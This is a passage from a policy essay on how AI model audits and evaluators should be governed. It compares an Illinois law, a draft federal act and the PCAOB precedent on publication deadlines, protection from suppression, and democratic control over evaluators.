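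A levy-funded board with a legal duty to publish could refuse, and a court would probably support it. The government would then have to replace the board and cut its budget, which would take longer. The PCAOB's experience suggests that the next reports would still appear, perhaps several months late and with fewer criticisms. A four-month delay is tolerable for annual audits but much worse for AI, because a company may have released a better model by the time the report comes out. The duty to publish would therefore need a deadline measured in weeks.

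Private auditors under the Illinois law would not answer to a federal official who could order them to stop. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the report to two state offices. Federal officials could press the developer to redact more of the report on national security grounds. They could also ask Congress to override the state law, but Congress would have to pass a bill to do so.

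Under the draft federal act, by contrast, the auditors would send their reports to the US center, where officials could ignore them. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that state attorneys general could receive the same confidential material and enforce the rules, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". A state could then sue a company over a violation that federal officials ignored. But the public would not necessarily see the audit, and a state could not sue a company that had a worrying model but had broken no rule.

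The Illinois rule does best in this scenario, even though its audits cover the least about model capabilities. Adding a short publication requirement to the federal draft would keep its broader audits and remove the easiest way to suppress them.

### Does insulation weaken democratic control?

Atkins has defended the SEC's power over the PCAOB on democratic grounds. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes him calling it "a crucial check on the considerable authority" that the board holds over audit firms, and comparing the fee to a tax. Voters never approved the fee or elected the board, so somebody who answers to an elected government should oversee both. The same argument applies to an AI evaluator, whose staff could be wrong or share a narrow view of which dangers matter. An endowed board that appoints its own successors would answer to almost nobody.

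The argument for government control is strongest for bodies that can punish people. The PCAOB can discipline audit firms, and a licensing office could put an AI auditor out of business, so governments should keep substantial control over such bodies. An evaluator that only tests and reports has much less power to abuse. If it publishes a bad assessment, the company can respond publicly and other testers can repeat the work.

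A government can also set an evaluator's priorities without controlling its findings. It could choose the director, budget and subjects of study, while the law required the evaluator to publish whatever it found. American labor statistics work roughly like this. On August 1, 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after it reported weak job figures. The bureau still published its next monthly report on schedule on September 5, and the figures were weak again.

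A legal duty to publish AI test results would need exceptions that the duty to publish a jobs report doesn't. The law could require a public summary within, say, 60 days of a completed test, giving the model's name, the dangers tested, the overall result and the subject of anything withheld. Officials could withhold details that would help an attacker, but only for a set period and with a written reason. For an unreleased model, the 60 days could start at release.

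The PCAOB's falling deficiency figures show the limit of requiring evaluators by law to publish their reports. Such a law doesn't make the reports honest, and a government that appoints the director can choose someone who will soften them. CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that companies' audit committees and Congress should ask how the final inspection reports differ from the drafts. An AI evaluator could keep every staff draft from the start and record each change and who ordered it. These records could stay confidential if a congressional committee or the GAO had the right to read them.
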